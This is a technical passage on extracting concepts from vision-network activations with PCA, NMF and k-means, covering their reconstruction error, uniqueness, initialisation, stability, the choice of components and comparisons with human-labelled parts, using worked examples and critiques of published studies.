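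The best k-means solution puts the first and fourth pixels in one group and the second and third in the other. The centroids are (3, 1.5, 0), which is 1.5m₁, and (1, 1.5, 2), which is ½m₁ + m₂. The squared error is 5, compared with zero for PCA and NMF. The first weight map is zero at the third pixel, even though that pixel contains plenty of m₁. It also has the same value at the first and fourth pixels, although one contains twice as much m₁ as the other.

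### Why PCA has the lowest error

The truncated singular value decomposition has the lowest squared error for any given k, a result known as the *Eckart–Young theorem*. To see why, take any M with orthonormal rows. With the weights AMᵀ, the squared error is, by Pythagoras,

‖A − WM‖² = ‖A‖² − ‖AMᵀ‖².

The first term is fixed, so the error is lowest when the components capture as much of the squared size of A as possible, and the decomposition chooses the directions that do this. NMF and k-means also reconstruct every pixel within a linear subspace of at most k dimensions. PCA finds the best of all such subspaces, so NMF and k-means cannot have a lower error.

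Requiring the components to be at right angles does not increase PCA's reconstruction error, because every subspace has a set of axes at right angles. The requirement only determines which axes describe the subspace. Rotating the axes within the subspace would leave the error unchanged, so a low error is poor evidence that the individual components are meaningful.

PCA has a further advantage because it subtracts the average and adds it back at the end, so the average acts as an extra component with a weight of 1 in every pixel. In the example, one direction plus the average leaves a squared error of 2.2, while one direction alone leaves 7.7. Zhang and colleagues noted that NMF has no such extra term, so comparisons at equal k slightly favour PCA. They also pointed out that when k increases, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another, whereas NMF finds a new set. In the example, the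 single NMF component at k = 1 points along (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), and at k = 2 it is replaced by m₁ and m₂.

### What PCA can miss, and what it can invent

Fel and colleagues warn that PCA can miss a concept that is present in every image of a class, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs. Suppose the four pixels had a fourth channel with the value 5 everywhere. Subtracting the average would turn this channel into zeros and leave the PCA directions unchanged. The constant pattern would remain only in the average, which analysts don't usually inspect as a component. NMF doesn't subtract the average, so at least one of its components has to account for the fives, though it may mix them with other patterns.

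PCA has this blind spot because it subtracts the average, not because its components are orthogonal, so the same decomposition without the subtraction doesn't have it. The problem is much greater when each row of A is the pooled activation of a whole image than when each row is the activation at one location. In pooled rows, a dog's head that appears in every image may contribute a nearly constant amount, which the subtraction mostly removes. With one row per location, the head covers some locations and not others, so PCA can detect the variation.

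PCA can also reconstruct activations that the network could never produce. With only the first direction and the average, the pixel (4, 2, 0) becomes about (3.94, 1.90, −0.14). A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the head never received one in training, and its response to the reconstruction may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. NMF can't cause this problem because it only adds non-negative numbers, and neither can clustering, because its centroids are averages of non-negative numbers.

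Fel and colleagues also question whether components at right angles suit the activations of a single class. The last layers draw the images of a class together, so the concepts within that class may well point in similar directions. Even m₁ and m₂ are about 78 degrees apart, so PCA can't return both. Requiring right angles is especially awkward after a ReLU. If one component has a positive entry in every channel, every component at right angles to it must be a contrast, with both positive and negative entries, because otherwise the products of their entries could not add up to zero.

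An analyst can still interpret a contrast by looking at images from both ends of it. On the first PCA direction, strongly negative weights indicate m₂ and strongly positive weights indicate m₁, so a map that shows only the positive side would leave out m₂. Fel and colleagues add that PCA's limitation may be useful when an analyst studies all classes at once, since differences between classes are then of interest.

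### Why non-negative components tend to be parts

PCA can build a pixel by adding too much and then taking some away. It describes the pixel (2, 1, 0), which is pure m₁, as the average plus 0.41 of the first direction minus 1.04 of the second. The third channel is zero only because these three contributions cancel:

1 − 0.21 − 0.79 = 0.

NMF components can't cancel each other out, so if a component is active in a channel where a pixel has a zero, giving it any positive weight adds an error that no other component can remove. A component that combined a wheel with grass would fit badly in every pixel that had only one of them, so the algorithm can reduce the error by separating the two. Fel and colleagues call the result a parts-based representation and contrast it with PCA's holistic patterns.

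The argument depends heavily on channels being zero at many pixels. If most channels are active everywhere, many more patterns fit inside a pixel and the condition rules out less. Pooling makes this more likely, because a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at every location. The argument also gives no reason to separate parts that always occur together in the same proportions, because one component reproduces them perfectly and splitting it would not reduce the error. Non-negativity therefore favours parts but does not guarantee them, and the parts it favours are those that vary independently in the probing set, which may not be what a person would call parts.

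### Non-negative weights and the concept cone

The wedge between two components is an example of a *concept cone*. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines the concept cone of M as the set of all sums of its components with non-negative weights.

For a fixed M, finding a pixel's non-negative weights means finding the point in the cone nearest to it. For example, the pixel (2, 0, 0) lies outside the cone of m₁ and m₂. The nearest point is on the cone's edge, at 0.8m₁, so non-negative least squares gives m₂ a weight of exactly zero. Fitting M means choosing a cone that comes as close as possible to the activation pixels. NMF also has to keep the cone inside the region where no channel is negative.

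Rocchi and colleagues use the cone to compare components from different methods. A direction found by one method is *recoverable* from another method's components if it lies in their cone. In the small example, both k-means centroids are recoverable from the NMF components, since they are 1.5m₁ and ½m₁ + m₂. But m₂ is not recoverable from the centroids, because isolating it would require subtracting some m₁. A centroid is an average of pixels, so it always lies among them and can't be purer than the data in its group. An NMF component can lie beyond all the pixels, so NMF could in principle find a concept that never occurs alone.

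PCA reconstructions can lie outside the cone, because the PCA condition restricts only the components and allows negative weights. In the example, the PCA weights are negative half the time. Rocchi and colleagues include the PCA condition in their list and write that all the methods listed have non-negative weights, but their proof covers only methods that enforce non-negative weights. K-means reconstructions lie in the cone but occupy only k points of it.

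Two cones can also overlap without sharing any components. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with the direction (1, 0) and two others at a small angle above and below it. Adding equal amounts of those two gives the direction (1, 0), so it is recoverable from them. The extreme case is the cone of the channels themselves, which contains every activation a ReLU can produce. Every non-negative component is recoverable from it, but the analyst learns nothing about the network from this.

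Their experiments show the same problem. They took directions from models trained on human-labelled concepts and measured *coverage*, the share of these directions' squared length that a set of discovered components can reproduce with non-negative weights. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the components of a trained sparse autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17, and those of a random, untrained one had 0.87. Yet the random components explained only about 32 per cent of the variation in how strongly the labelled concepts were active in an image, compared with 71 per cent for the trained components. Randomly scattered directions can apparently span a wide cone without matching anything in particular. An analyst comparing two factorisations should therefore check whether their components point in similar directions and are active in the same images, as well as whether one cone contains the other.

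### Why clustering cannot express mixtures

K-means allows each pixel only one component, at a fixed strength. A pixel that shows both a wheel and grass has to go in the wheel group, the grass group, or a separate group for the combination. In the small example, k-means needs four centroids to reproduce the four pixels exactly, while NMF needs two components. With ten concepts that can occur alone or in any pair, clustering would need 55 centroids even if every concept always had the same strength.

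A centroid is easy to interpret because it is the average of a definite group of examples, and an analyst can look at the examples nearest to it. Fel and colleagues also regard it as a safe reconstruction that stays close to the observed activations. This is true for a compact group, but the average of a scattered group can fall in a gap between the observed activations.

NMF is closely related to clustering, and becomes more like it if the columns of W, which hold the weights, must be at right angles to each other. Because the weights cannot be negative, no pixel can then have a positive weight in two columns, since the product of those weights would be positive and nothing could cancel it. Each pixel therefore has at most one component, as in clustering, although the amount of that component can still vary. Fel and colleagues state that NMF becomes equivalent to k-means if the components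 must be at right angles, but that condition would group channels rather than pixels, because each channel could belong to only one component.

### How the methods compared on real networks

Fel and colleagues tested the three methods on the penultimate layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used the ten ImageNet classes of Imagenette, a small benchmark, with 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training photographs of a class, so most of these were probably crops. The averages for ResNet50 were:

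| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of weights that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability of the components | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the real and reconstructed distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Lower is better in every row except the share of zeros, where a higher value means fewer components describe each image. The paper's text defines this measure as the share of weights that are *not* zero, but the figures only make sense as the share that are zero. PCA almost never gives a weight of exactly zero, so its share of non-zero weights should be near 1, not 0. For k-means, one weight in k is non-zero, so a share of 0.95 zeros would correspond to k = 20.

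PCA had the lowest error in all three networks, as the theorem implies. NMF's error was slightly higher, at 0.63 against 0.60 in EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 against 0.73 in MobileNetV2. If the relative error is the norm of the residual divided by the norm of A, as its name suggests, then in ResNet50 PCA left 29 per cent of the squared norm of the activations unexplained, NMF 32 per cent and k-means 44 per cent. The non-negativity constraint therefore increased the error much less than the one-component rule of k-means did.

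Fel and colleagues measured instability by extracting components from different subsets of 1,000 images, pairing the most similar ones and comparing their directions. PCA was the least stable in every network, and k-means the most stable. Part of the gap may be trivial, because a PCA direction and its exact opposite fit the data equally well, so a comparison that takes signs into account can treat two identical axes as completely different.

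The last two rows measure whether the reconstructions look like real activations. The distance between distributions is how far, on average, the reconstructed activations would have to move, as points in space, to match the distribution of the real ones. For the other measure, Fel and colleagues calculated how far each reconstruction was from the nearest real activations. PCA did worst on this second measure in ResNet50, which fits the concern about negative values, but it did best on the first.

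Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offers the most appealing compromise. The argument for NMF is that it is only slightly less accurate than PCA, is much more stable, and can still describe mixtures. In ResNet50, however, it was not the sole best method on any measure, and it scored exactly the same as k-means on both kinds of distance. None of these measures can show whether people find NMF's components easier to recognise. Fel and colleagues also repeated the comparison at four depths of ResNet50 and found that the measures generally favoured the last layer, which supports the usual choice of that layer.

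### A comparison that seems to favour clustering

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) reached a different ranking in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. They worked with single activation pixels, as the earlier methods did, and compared sparse autoencoders, classical dictionary learning and *bisecting k-means*, which repeatedly splits a group in two until there are enough groups. Bisecting k-means had the lowest error in six of the eight ResNet50 layers they reported, with values from 0.37 to 0.69. The sparse autoencoder did better only in the two deepest layers, with an error of 0.48 against 0.51 in the last.

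This is consistent with the finding that k-means had the highest error, because Kim and colleagues took only the centroids from k-means and computed the weights separately, using *Lasso regression*. Lasso minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero but lets a pixel mix several centroids. In the earliest layer, 99.47 per cent of the weights were zero, which leaves about 11 of the 2,048 centroids per pixel, compared with exactly one in ordinary k-means.

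Kim and colleagues also used far more components, eight for every channel, so the earliest layer had 2,048 components in a space of 256 dimensions. They tested neither PCA nor NMF. PCA can't have more than 256 directions in that layer and would reproduce the activations perfectly with all of them, so the Eckart–Young theorem isn't useful in this setting. In the deepest layers, there were 16,384 centroids for a sample of 50,000 pixels, so each centroid was the mean of about three pixels on average. Components this close to individual examples can reconstruct the sample well without summarising it much.

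The competing methods were weak too. In the six layers where k-means won, the sparse autoencoders had relative errors between 1.25 and 1.90. Replacing every activation with zero would give an error of 1, so the autoencoders were probably poorly fitted. Classical dictionary learning had errors between 0.60 and 0.82, and Kim and colleagues left it out of the two deepest layers because it took too much computation.

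Kim and colleagues also sampled differently, taking one pixel from each image and favouring locations that contributed more to the network's output, so that backgrounds such as sky and grass would not dominate. Regardless of the error, they had reason to prefer centroids because an analyst can check what a centroid represents by looking up the real pixels closest to it. Their result is good evidence that averages of real activations can serve as components when there are many of them and each pixel can combine several, but it doesn't support assigning each pixel to a single concept.

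## Would another run or another analyst find the same components?

Repeating a factorisation can produce different components even when the network stays the same. Several sets of components may fit the activations equally well, or the algorithm may reach a different solution because it started from a different point. A second analyst may also choose a different number of components, another layer or other images. Distinguishing these causes helps because a better algorithm can improve the fit but can't determine which of several equally good sets is the right one.

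### Different components with the same fit

If W and M may contain any numbers, the components are never unique. Take any k by k matrix T that has an inverse. Then

WM = (WT)(T⁻¹M),

so the components T⁻¹M with the weights WT reproduce the activations exactly as well as the originals do. The new components are mixtures of the old ones, and the new weights undo the mixing. PCA removes nearly all of this freedom by requiring right angles and putting the directions in order of the variation they account for. Only the sign of each direction remains open, unless two directions account for equal amounts of variation, in which case any rotation of the pair fits equally well.

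NMF allows only those T that leave no negative number in WT or T⁻¹M. Reordering the components or stretching them always passes this test and does no harm. Sometimes a T that mixes the components passes as well. Suppose that the activation pixels are sums of

p₁ = (2, 1, 1) and p₂ = (1, 1, 2).

The components q₁ = (3, 1, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1, 3) fit the same pixels, because

p₁ = ⅔q₁ + ⅓q₂ and p₂ = ⅓q₁ + ⅔q₂.

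A pixel with u parts of p₁ and v parts of p₂ therefore has (2u + v)/3 parts of q₁ and (u + 2v)/3 parts of q₂, and neither amount can be negative. For four such pixels, the weights are:

| Activation pixel | Weights of p₁ and p₂ | Weights of q₁ and q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| (3, 2, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 2 and 0 | 1.33 and 0.67 |

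Both pairs reproduce every pixel exactly, but their weight maps differ. If p₁ is "wheel" and p₂ is "grass", the first pair's maps show only wheel at the first pixel, while the second pair's maps show both components at every pixel.

There are infinitely many other pairs. Every vector in the plane of p₁ and p₂ with a middle entry of 1 has the form (t, 1, 3 − t), and t must lie between 0 and 3 to avoid negative entries. The pixels span t = 1 to t = 2, so one component can have any t from 2 to 3, and the other any t from 0 to 1. The components m₁ = (2, 1, 0) and m₂ = (0, 1, 2) from the earlier example cannot vary in this way, because the pixels there reach both ends of the permitted range.

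The network's predictions don't help us choose between the two pairs either. *FACE* penalises reconstructions that change the prediction, and presents this penalty as a way of separating useful components from spurious ones. The penalty can favour one reconstruction over another, but it depends only on the product WM. Both pairs here have the same product, so they receive the same penalty.

### When non-negativity is enough

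When the fit is exact and A has rank k, the components are unique, apart from their order and scale, if each one has a channel in which no other component is active and a location where it occurs alone.

To see why, suppose there is another exact factorisation with k components. Its components lie in the same k-dimensional space as the true ones, so each is a combination of them. The combination can't subtract any true component, because that component's private channel would become negative. Each new component is therefore either a true component or a mixture of several. At a location where one true component occurs alone, a mixture would add other components that nothing could cancel, so the true component must be among the new ones. This holds for all k true components, so the two sets are the same.

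In the example above, p₁ and p₂ each occur alone, but neither has a private channel. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave the best-known conditions for uniqueness in 2003. Their conditions also require private channels, a property Donoho and Stodden called *separability*, but they require data that contain every combination of the parts instead of locations with a single component.

It is hard to know how often activations come close to meeting such conditions. Fong and Vedaldi found that many concepts share channels, which is evidence against private channels. However, a channel only has to be private to one of the k components fitted to a particular probing set. A channel that responds to both wheels and faces could still be private to wheels in a set of photographs without people. Real fits also leave a residual, so the proof is at best a guide to what reduces the ambiguity.

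Collins and colleagues argue that ReLU helps because it produces true zeros. NMF components can't cancel each other out, so if a pixel is zero in some channel, an exact fit can't describe that pixel using any component that is active in that channel. The more zeros a pixel has, the fewer ways there are to describe it.

This is a good reason to expect less ambiguity, but it doesn't prove uniqueness, because the positions of the zeros matter. Suppose p₁, p₂ and all the pixels had a fourth channel that was always zero. A quarter of the activations would then be zero, and q₁ and q₂ would still fit. An approximate fit can also have a small positive number where the activation is zero. The argument is also weaker for the pooled crops in *CRAFT*, which keep fewer of these zeros. In that paper, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is generally not unique.

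### Proofs that concepts can be recovered

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, study a more general form of the problem. They assume that an unknown distribution generates the amounts of the concepts and that an unknown process turns them into activations. The concepts are *identifiable* if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of activations contain the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

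One of their examples shows how this can fail. An activation takes the values u and v equally often. One possible explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one always producing u and the other always producing v. Another is that one concept is present three-quarters of the time and produces u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Under the first explanation, v always comes from the same concept, but under the second, it is equally likely to come from either. More data would not show which explanation is right, because both predict u half the time and v half the time.

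Their main result, the *intersection theorem*, reduces the question to comparing two sets of transformations of the concepts. One set contains the transformations after which the concepts still satisfy the assumptions about their distribution. The other contains those that a permitted change in the process can offset, so that the activations stay the same. If only harmless transformations belong to both sets, the concepts are identifiable. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, including that every permitted combination of concepts can occur.

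Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent concepts, shows how the theorem works. If the activations are linear functions of the concepts and no information is lost, any invertible linear transformation of the concepts fits the activations equally well, because the linear functions can be adjusted to compensate. Requiring the concepts to be independent, with a variance of 1, leaves only rotations and reflections. Independent Gaussian variables of equal variance look the same after any rotation, but this symmetry disappears if at most one concept is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar conclude that only the order of the concepts is then undetermined, but their signs are too, since reversing a concept's sign changes neither its variance nor its independence.

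The other main example is sparse dictionary learning, in which there may be more concepts than channels but at most s are active at once. The components are identifiable up to order and scale if every set of 2s components is linearly independent. The condition uses 2s because two descriptions of the same activation each use at most s components, so their difference uses at most 2s. If those are linearly independent, the difference can be zero only when the two descriptions are identical. The usual assumptions behind sparse autoencoders don't include this condition, so they don't provide the same guarantee.

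With q₁ and q₂, no pixel contains just one component, so an analyst can rule them out in favour of p₁ and p₂ by assuming that each concept sometimes occurs alone, or by preferring as few active components per pixel as possible. Ordinary NMF imposes neither condition. The proofs also assume unlimited data and a correct model, but an analyst would want to find out whether a trained network satisfies the model rather than assume it.

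### Where the algorithm starts

Finding the best non-negative factorisation is NP-hard (see the section on computation), so practical algorithms start from some values and improve them until they can't reduce the error any further. The simplest start fills W and M with random non-negative numbers. Different random numbers can lead to fits of different quality, so analysts often run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest error. This reduces the risk of a poor fit, but it doesn't determine which components to choose when different factorisations have the same error. For example, the algorithm would stay at either p₁ and p₂ or q₁ and q₂ if it started there with the right weights.

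The usual alternative is *non-negative double singular value decomposition*, or NNDSVD. It starts from the first k directions of the singular value decomposition and their weights. The first direction of a non-negative matrix needs no negative entries, so it can serve as a component unchanged. Later directions and their weights normally have both positive and negative entries, so the method separates the two and drops the minus signs. This gives two candidates for each of these directions, each with a non-negative component and non-negative weights, and the method keeps the larger.

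In the earlier example with the pixels m₁, m₂, m₁ + m₂ and 2m₁, the first direction is (0.81, 0.53, 0.24). The second is (0.42, −0.23, −0.88), and its weights at the four pixels are 0.60, −1.99, −1.39 and 1.20. The positive candidate is (0.42, 0, 0), with weights at the first and fourth pixels. The negative candidate, with its signs flipped, is (0, 0.23, 0.88), with weights at the second and third pixels, which both contain m₂. The length of the component times the length of its column of weights is 0.56 for the positive candidate and 2.21 for the negative one, so the method keeps the negative one. The first starting component is then within 16 degrees of m₁, and the second is within 12 degrees of m₂.

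This starting point contains exact zeros, which multiplicative updates can't change. The zeros happen to be in the right places here, but variants of the method replace them with small positive numbers so that the updates can correct any that are not.

*FACE* compares random and NNDSVD starts on a ResNet-34 and images of ImageNet's "golf" class. Random starts gave a mean squared error of 0.74, compared with 0.44 for NNDSVD. The components found on different subsets of the data also agreed less with random starts, with a stability score of 0.64 against 0.84. So the starting values can matter a great deal, although this test covered only one class and included the penalty on changed predictions, which ordinary NMF lacks. Some of the random runs may also have stopped too early, because they converged more slowly and the optimisation stopped as soon as the total loss changed by less than 0.001.

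NNDSVD gives the same starting point every time if the singular value decomposition is exact, and almost the same one if the software approximates it. Two analysts who use it on the same activations will therefore agree on the components, whether or not the data determine them. To test whether the data determine the components, an analyst has to try other starting points too. If several runs reach nearly the same error with different components, the analysts agreed because they shared a starting point, not because of the network.

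### Measuring agreement between runs

Components have no natural order, so component 3 of one run may correspond to component 8 of another. To compare runs, an analyst pairs their components, usually so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages the similarity over the pairs. *DUNE* (2026) does this for several methods on DINOv2, a non-convolutional vision network. One of these methods is semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the components but not in the weights. The test fits semi-NMF to the same data from three random starts.

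PCA has no random start, so repeated fits to the same data should give the same components. But in a test that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes, PCA was the least stable method when fitted to different subsets of the images. A method can therefore be repeatable and still depend heavily on which images the analyst collected.

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two components are, can mislead with NMF because non-negative vectors are never more than 90 degrees apart, and many are much closer. If the entries of two unrelated components were random numbers between 0 and 1, their cosine would be about 0.75 in a layer with many channels. Real components contain more small values, which lowers this figure, but a cosine well above zero is still poor evidence of agreement. Even components with a high cosine can differ in ways that matter. In the example above, the cosine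 is 0.90 both between p₁ and q₁ and between p₂ and q₂, but the p components and the q components lead to different maps.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) factorises each model's representations with NMF from five random starts, compares all ten pairs of runs using squared cosines, and corrects the scores for chance agreement. Across 8,100 components, the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.995, with a median of 0.84 and half of them between 0.75 and 0.90. Most components were thus fairly repeatable, but an analyst could not tell which ones from a single run. The test varied only the starting values for NMF, and training each network again would probably lower the agreement further.

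There is also indirect evidence from convolutional networks in *FACE*, which reports five runs of ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, with different random seeds. On ResNet-34 and ImageNet, the mean reconstruction error was 0.296, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A measure of how unevenly importance was spread over the components varied much more, with a mean of 0.537 and a standard deviation of 0.071. We would expect this if different components fit equally well, but the importance estimates could also vary even if the components were the same.

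Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that such measurements can mislead. Earlier work presented the archetypal sparse autoencoder as especially stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this stability to the starting values and the design of the measure. Its experiments use a vision network's activations for pictures of rabbits and a small language model's activations for encyclopaedia text. They subtract the average activation first, since two sets of components can otherwise look similar just because both lie close to that average. NMF works on activations without subtracting the average, so the same concern applies to it.

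### Choosing the number of components

Increasing the number of components, k, can't raise the error of the best factorisation, because a new component could always have weights of zero. Analysts therefore need some criterion besides the error to decide when to stop adding components.

Collins and colleagues compared their components with parts that people had outlined in five sets of photographs. In one set, which showed a gymnast, the body separated into finer parts as k rose. They interpreted such sequences as a hierarchy in which larger concepts contain smaller ones.

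The hierarchy is looser than this example suggests, because NMF fits all the components afresh for each k. For a set of elephants, the three components at k = 3 matched the back and head, the torso, and the legs. At k = 4, one component matched the torso, back and head together, and the other three matched the head, the torso and the legs separately. In photographs of motorbikes, a component for people was present at k = 2, absent at k = 3 and present again at k = 4. Other components hardly changed. In pictures of the pyramids, one component's overlap with the pyramids was 56, 55 and 52 per cent at k = 2, 3 and 4, and another's overlap with the camels was 36, 36 and 37 per cent. An analyst can reasonably trust a component more if it persists in this way.

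Collins and colleagues found that the average overlap was highest with k between 3 and 5. They point out that this depends partly on how finely people had outlined the parts. With k = 3, for example, two of the motorbike components covered the top and bottom of the wheels, which the annotations did not distinguish. The scoring also favours small k, because it marks the strongest quarter of each component's map across the whole set of images, regardless of the size of the part. A part that fills 5 per cent of the image area could therefore reach an overlap of at most 20 per cent, even with a perfectly placed component. Components become more local as k rises, so this rule lowers their scores more.

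*CRAFT* and *FACE* use 25 components, a number chosen for its effect on the network's predictions rather than for how well the components match outlined parts. *FACE* tried values from 5 to 50 and measured how quickly the network's accuracy recovered as the most important components were added back one by one, and how quickly it fell when they were removed. Both scores improved sharply up to about 25 components and then levelled off.

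The formula for these scores could produce much of this pattern by itself. The insertion score averages accuracy over all the steps from no components to k. If accuracy jumped from zero to its full value with the third component, whatever the value of k, the score would be 0.50 for k = 5, 0.90 for k = 25 and 0.95 for k = 50, because more steps follow the third. In practice, the number of components needed may change with k, because a larger k may spread a concept over more of them. Still, the curve is weak evidence that 25 is the right number. A handful of components may suit an analyst who wants to divide an image into its main parts, while a larger number may suit one who wants to preserve the prediction.

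### Choosing a layer, and factorising again at an earlier one

The layer and the architecture matter too. In VGG-19, Collins and colleagues found that components from different *blocks*, the groups of layers between pooling steps, differed clearly in how well they matched the outlined parts. Within a block, the match did not improve steadily with depth. The components of ResNet-101 matched the parts distinctly less well than those of the VGG networks.

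Increasing k can't always make up for a poorly chosen layer. Suppose an earlier layer represents two concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every filter in a later layer adds these two channels. Both concepts then produce the same activations in the later layer, so no number of components can separate them there, even though they are still distinct in the earlier layer.

The recursion in *CRAFT* uses this when a component makes no sense. It takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest weights for that component (1,000 out of 10,000, for example), pools their activations at an earlier layer and factorises them with NMF. This gives a set of sub-concepts, and the analyst can repeat the process with any of them. Fel and colleagues see factorising the images of one class as an instance of the same idea, because the class is a group formed at the network's output that the analyst divides at an earlier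 layer.

In tests with people, the sub-concepts were slightly easier to recognise than the concepts they came from. But the analyst also has to choose which component to divide, how far back to go and how many sub-concepts to look for. The 10 per cent threshold is the same for rare and common concepts. If only 2 per cent of the crops contain a concept, four-fifths of the selected crops lack it, and the new components may describe unrelated things. If 40 per cent contain it, the selection leaves out at least three-quarters of the examples, including most of the weaker ones.

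Comparing components from different layers is harder than comparing runs at one layer. Each layer has its own channels, so a component and its sub-concept are directions in different spaces, and the angle between them is meaningless. An analyst can only compare the crops or locations where each is strong.

### Choosing the images

Because the factorisation minimises squared error, it tends to find patterns that are common and strong in the probing set. Suppose wheels account for 5 per cent of the total squared activation in a set of car photographs. If the analyst adds equally large sets for nine other classes without wheels, and their activations are of similar size, the share falls to 0.5 per cent. With the same k, the algorithm may no longer produce a component for wheels. Factorising one class at a time is therefore sensible for finding the parts of that class, while a mixed set is more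 likely to show what distinguishes the classes.

A mixed set of images can also make the factorisation less ambiguous. If wheels appear only on cars and always next to bodywork, there may be no location where either pattern occurs alone. Pictures of bicycles and of wheels leaning against a wall could provide such locations, while more pictures of cars might not.

The components can also depend on how an analyst chooses images for a class. *CRAFT* selects them by predicted label, so its probing sets can include the network's mistakes, such as a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. Fel and colleagues trace this error to two concepts from the shovel class, dirt and the ski pants that people wear to clear snow. Selecting by true label would exclude this picture from the shovel set but include shovels that the network failed to recognise. *FACE* derives its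 components only from images whose true and predicted labels match.

Selecting images by predicted label includes those the network wrongly assigned to the class, but the factorisation may not give them their own component, because a few images in a set of 1,000 contribute little to the squared error. An analyst mainly interested in mistakes could factorise those images separately, or score them with the existing components and look at the residual.

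These choices can change the explanation a user gets. *FACE* compares its results with those of CRAFT and ICE on ResNet-34 networks, and all three methods use forms of NMF. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important component was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE the features of the face. *FACE* presents its explanation as the one that shows what the network relies on, because it preserves the predictions best. That may be right, but a user who ran only one of the methods would not know that the other two give different explanations.

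## Do people recognise the components?

Factorisation produces components without names, so an analyst needs to know whether people can recognise them. The quickest check is to compare the weight maps with objects and parts that people have already outlined. Experiments with participants take longer but test recognition more directly. Participants match images to components, pick out an image that doesn't belong, or try to predict the network's output.

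### Overlap with labelled parts

Collins and colleagues outlined parts in five sets of photographs from iCoseg, a collection in which each set shows the same objects on one occasion. For the scores below, they factorised the activations of VGG-19's deepest convolutional layer and treated the strongest quarter of each component's map as its region. If the region covered more than half of a part, they gave the component that part's name. The component's score was the overlap between its region and all the parts it was named after, combined.

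With three components, the scores for the elephants were 46 per cent for the back and head, 25 per cent for the torso and 21 per cent for the legs. For the Taj Mahal, they were 45 per cent for the main building, 40 per cent for the dome and 13 per cent for the towers. The components clearly follow parts of the objects, but only roughly, and they do worst on thin parts.

This way of matching is lenient, because a component's score does not fall when it merges several parts. Suppose a region exactly covers an animal's head and torso, and the torso is three times as large as the head. The component gets both names and a score of 100 per cent. *DisParQ* (2026), which studies part concepts in newer vision models, pairs each concept with at most one part. Under that rule, the same region would score 75 per cent for the torso, and the head would have no match.

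Collins and colleagues also used PASCAL-Parts, a larger and more varied collection. For cows and horses, they named the three components themselves after looking at the maps for only five of about 140 images. This comes closer to testing whether a person can recognise a component. They compared the overlaps with those of a model that other researchers had trained on labelled parts, with built-in assumptions about the size and arrangement of the parts:

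| Part | Component (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| Cow, neck and torso | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| Cow, legs | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| Horse, head | 28.9 | 47.2 |
| Horse, neck and torso | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| Horse, legs | 28.9 | 38.2 |

The components nearly matched the trained model on the heads and torsos of cows, although the network was not trained on labelled parts, but they did much worse than the model on horses. The names chosen from five images also seem to have fit most of the other images. However, Collins and colleagues only had to match three known labels to three components, which is much easier than naming a component from scratch.

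Some of the low scores come from the coarse maps rather than from the components. One component consistently picked out the wheels of aeroplanes but still had a low overlap. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each location of this layer stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A wheel 8 pixels across would fill at most a quarter of a block, so even a perfectly placed component would spill over the wheel's edges. Coarseness may also partly explain why ResNet-101's components matched the parts less well than those of the VGG networks, because ResNet-101's last layer has half as many locations in each direction.

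### Finding the whole object

With a single component, the same method can look for the object that a set of images has in common. Collins and colleagues compared these regions with the results of earlier methods designed for the task, one of which had learned from labelled examples. The overlaps with the outlined object were:

| Image set | One component (%) | With sharpened outlines (%) | Best earlier method (%) |
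|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Gymnast | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

They describe their results as comparable to those of the earlier methods, but the results are comparable on only two of the five sets. The strongest-quarter rule accounts for part of the gap, because it caps the score at 50 per cent for an object that fills half the image.

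A larger test used PASCAL VOC 2007, with 69 to 2,008 images for each of 20 classes. Collins and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region of each map and counted the box as correct if it overlapped a labelled box by more than 50 per cent. On average, 42.87 per cent of the boxes were correct, compared with 41.97 per cent for the best earlier method. Sharpening the outlines raised the figure to 43.51 per cent.

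Results varied widely between the classes. The single component did better than the best earlier method in 8 classes, worse in 11 and equally well in one. It was correct for 79 per cent of cats and 67 per cent of dogs, but only 10 per cent of bottles and 4 per cent of chairs. This is a respectable result for such a simple method, but it is weak evidence about concepts, because the test only measures whether the component finds the main object.

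Collins and colleagues warn that a single component can highlight the background instead of the object, since nothing in the squared error favours objects. If water fills most of every boat photograph and activates the layer strongly, the best single component may well be water, which the test would count as a failure even though water is a good concept.

### Later comparisons with labelled parts

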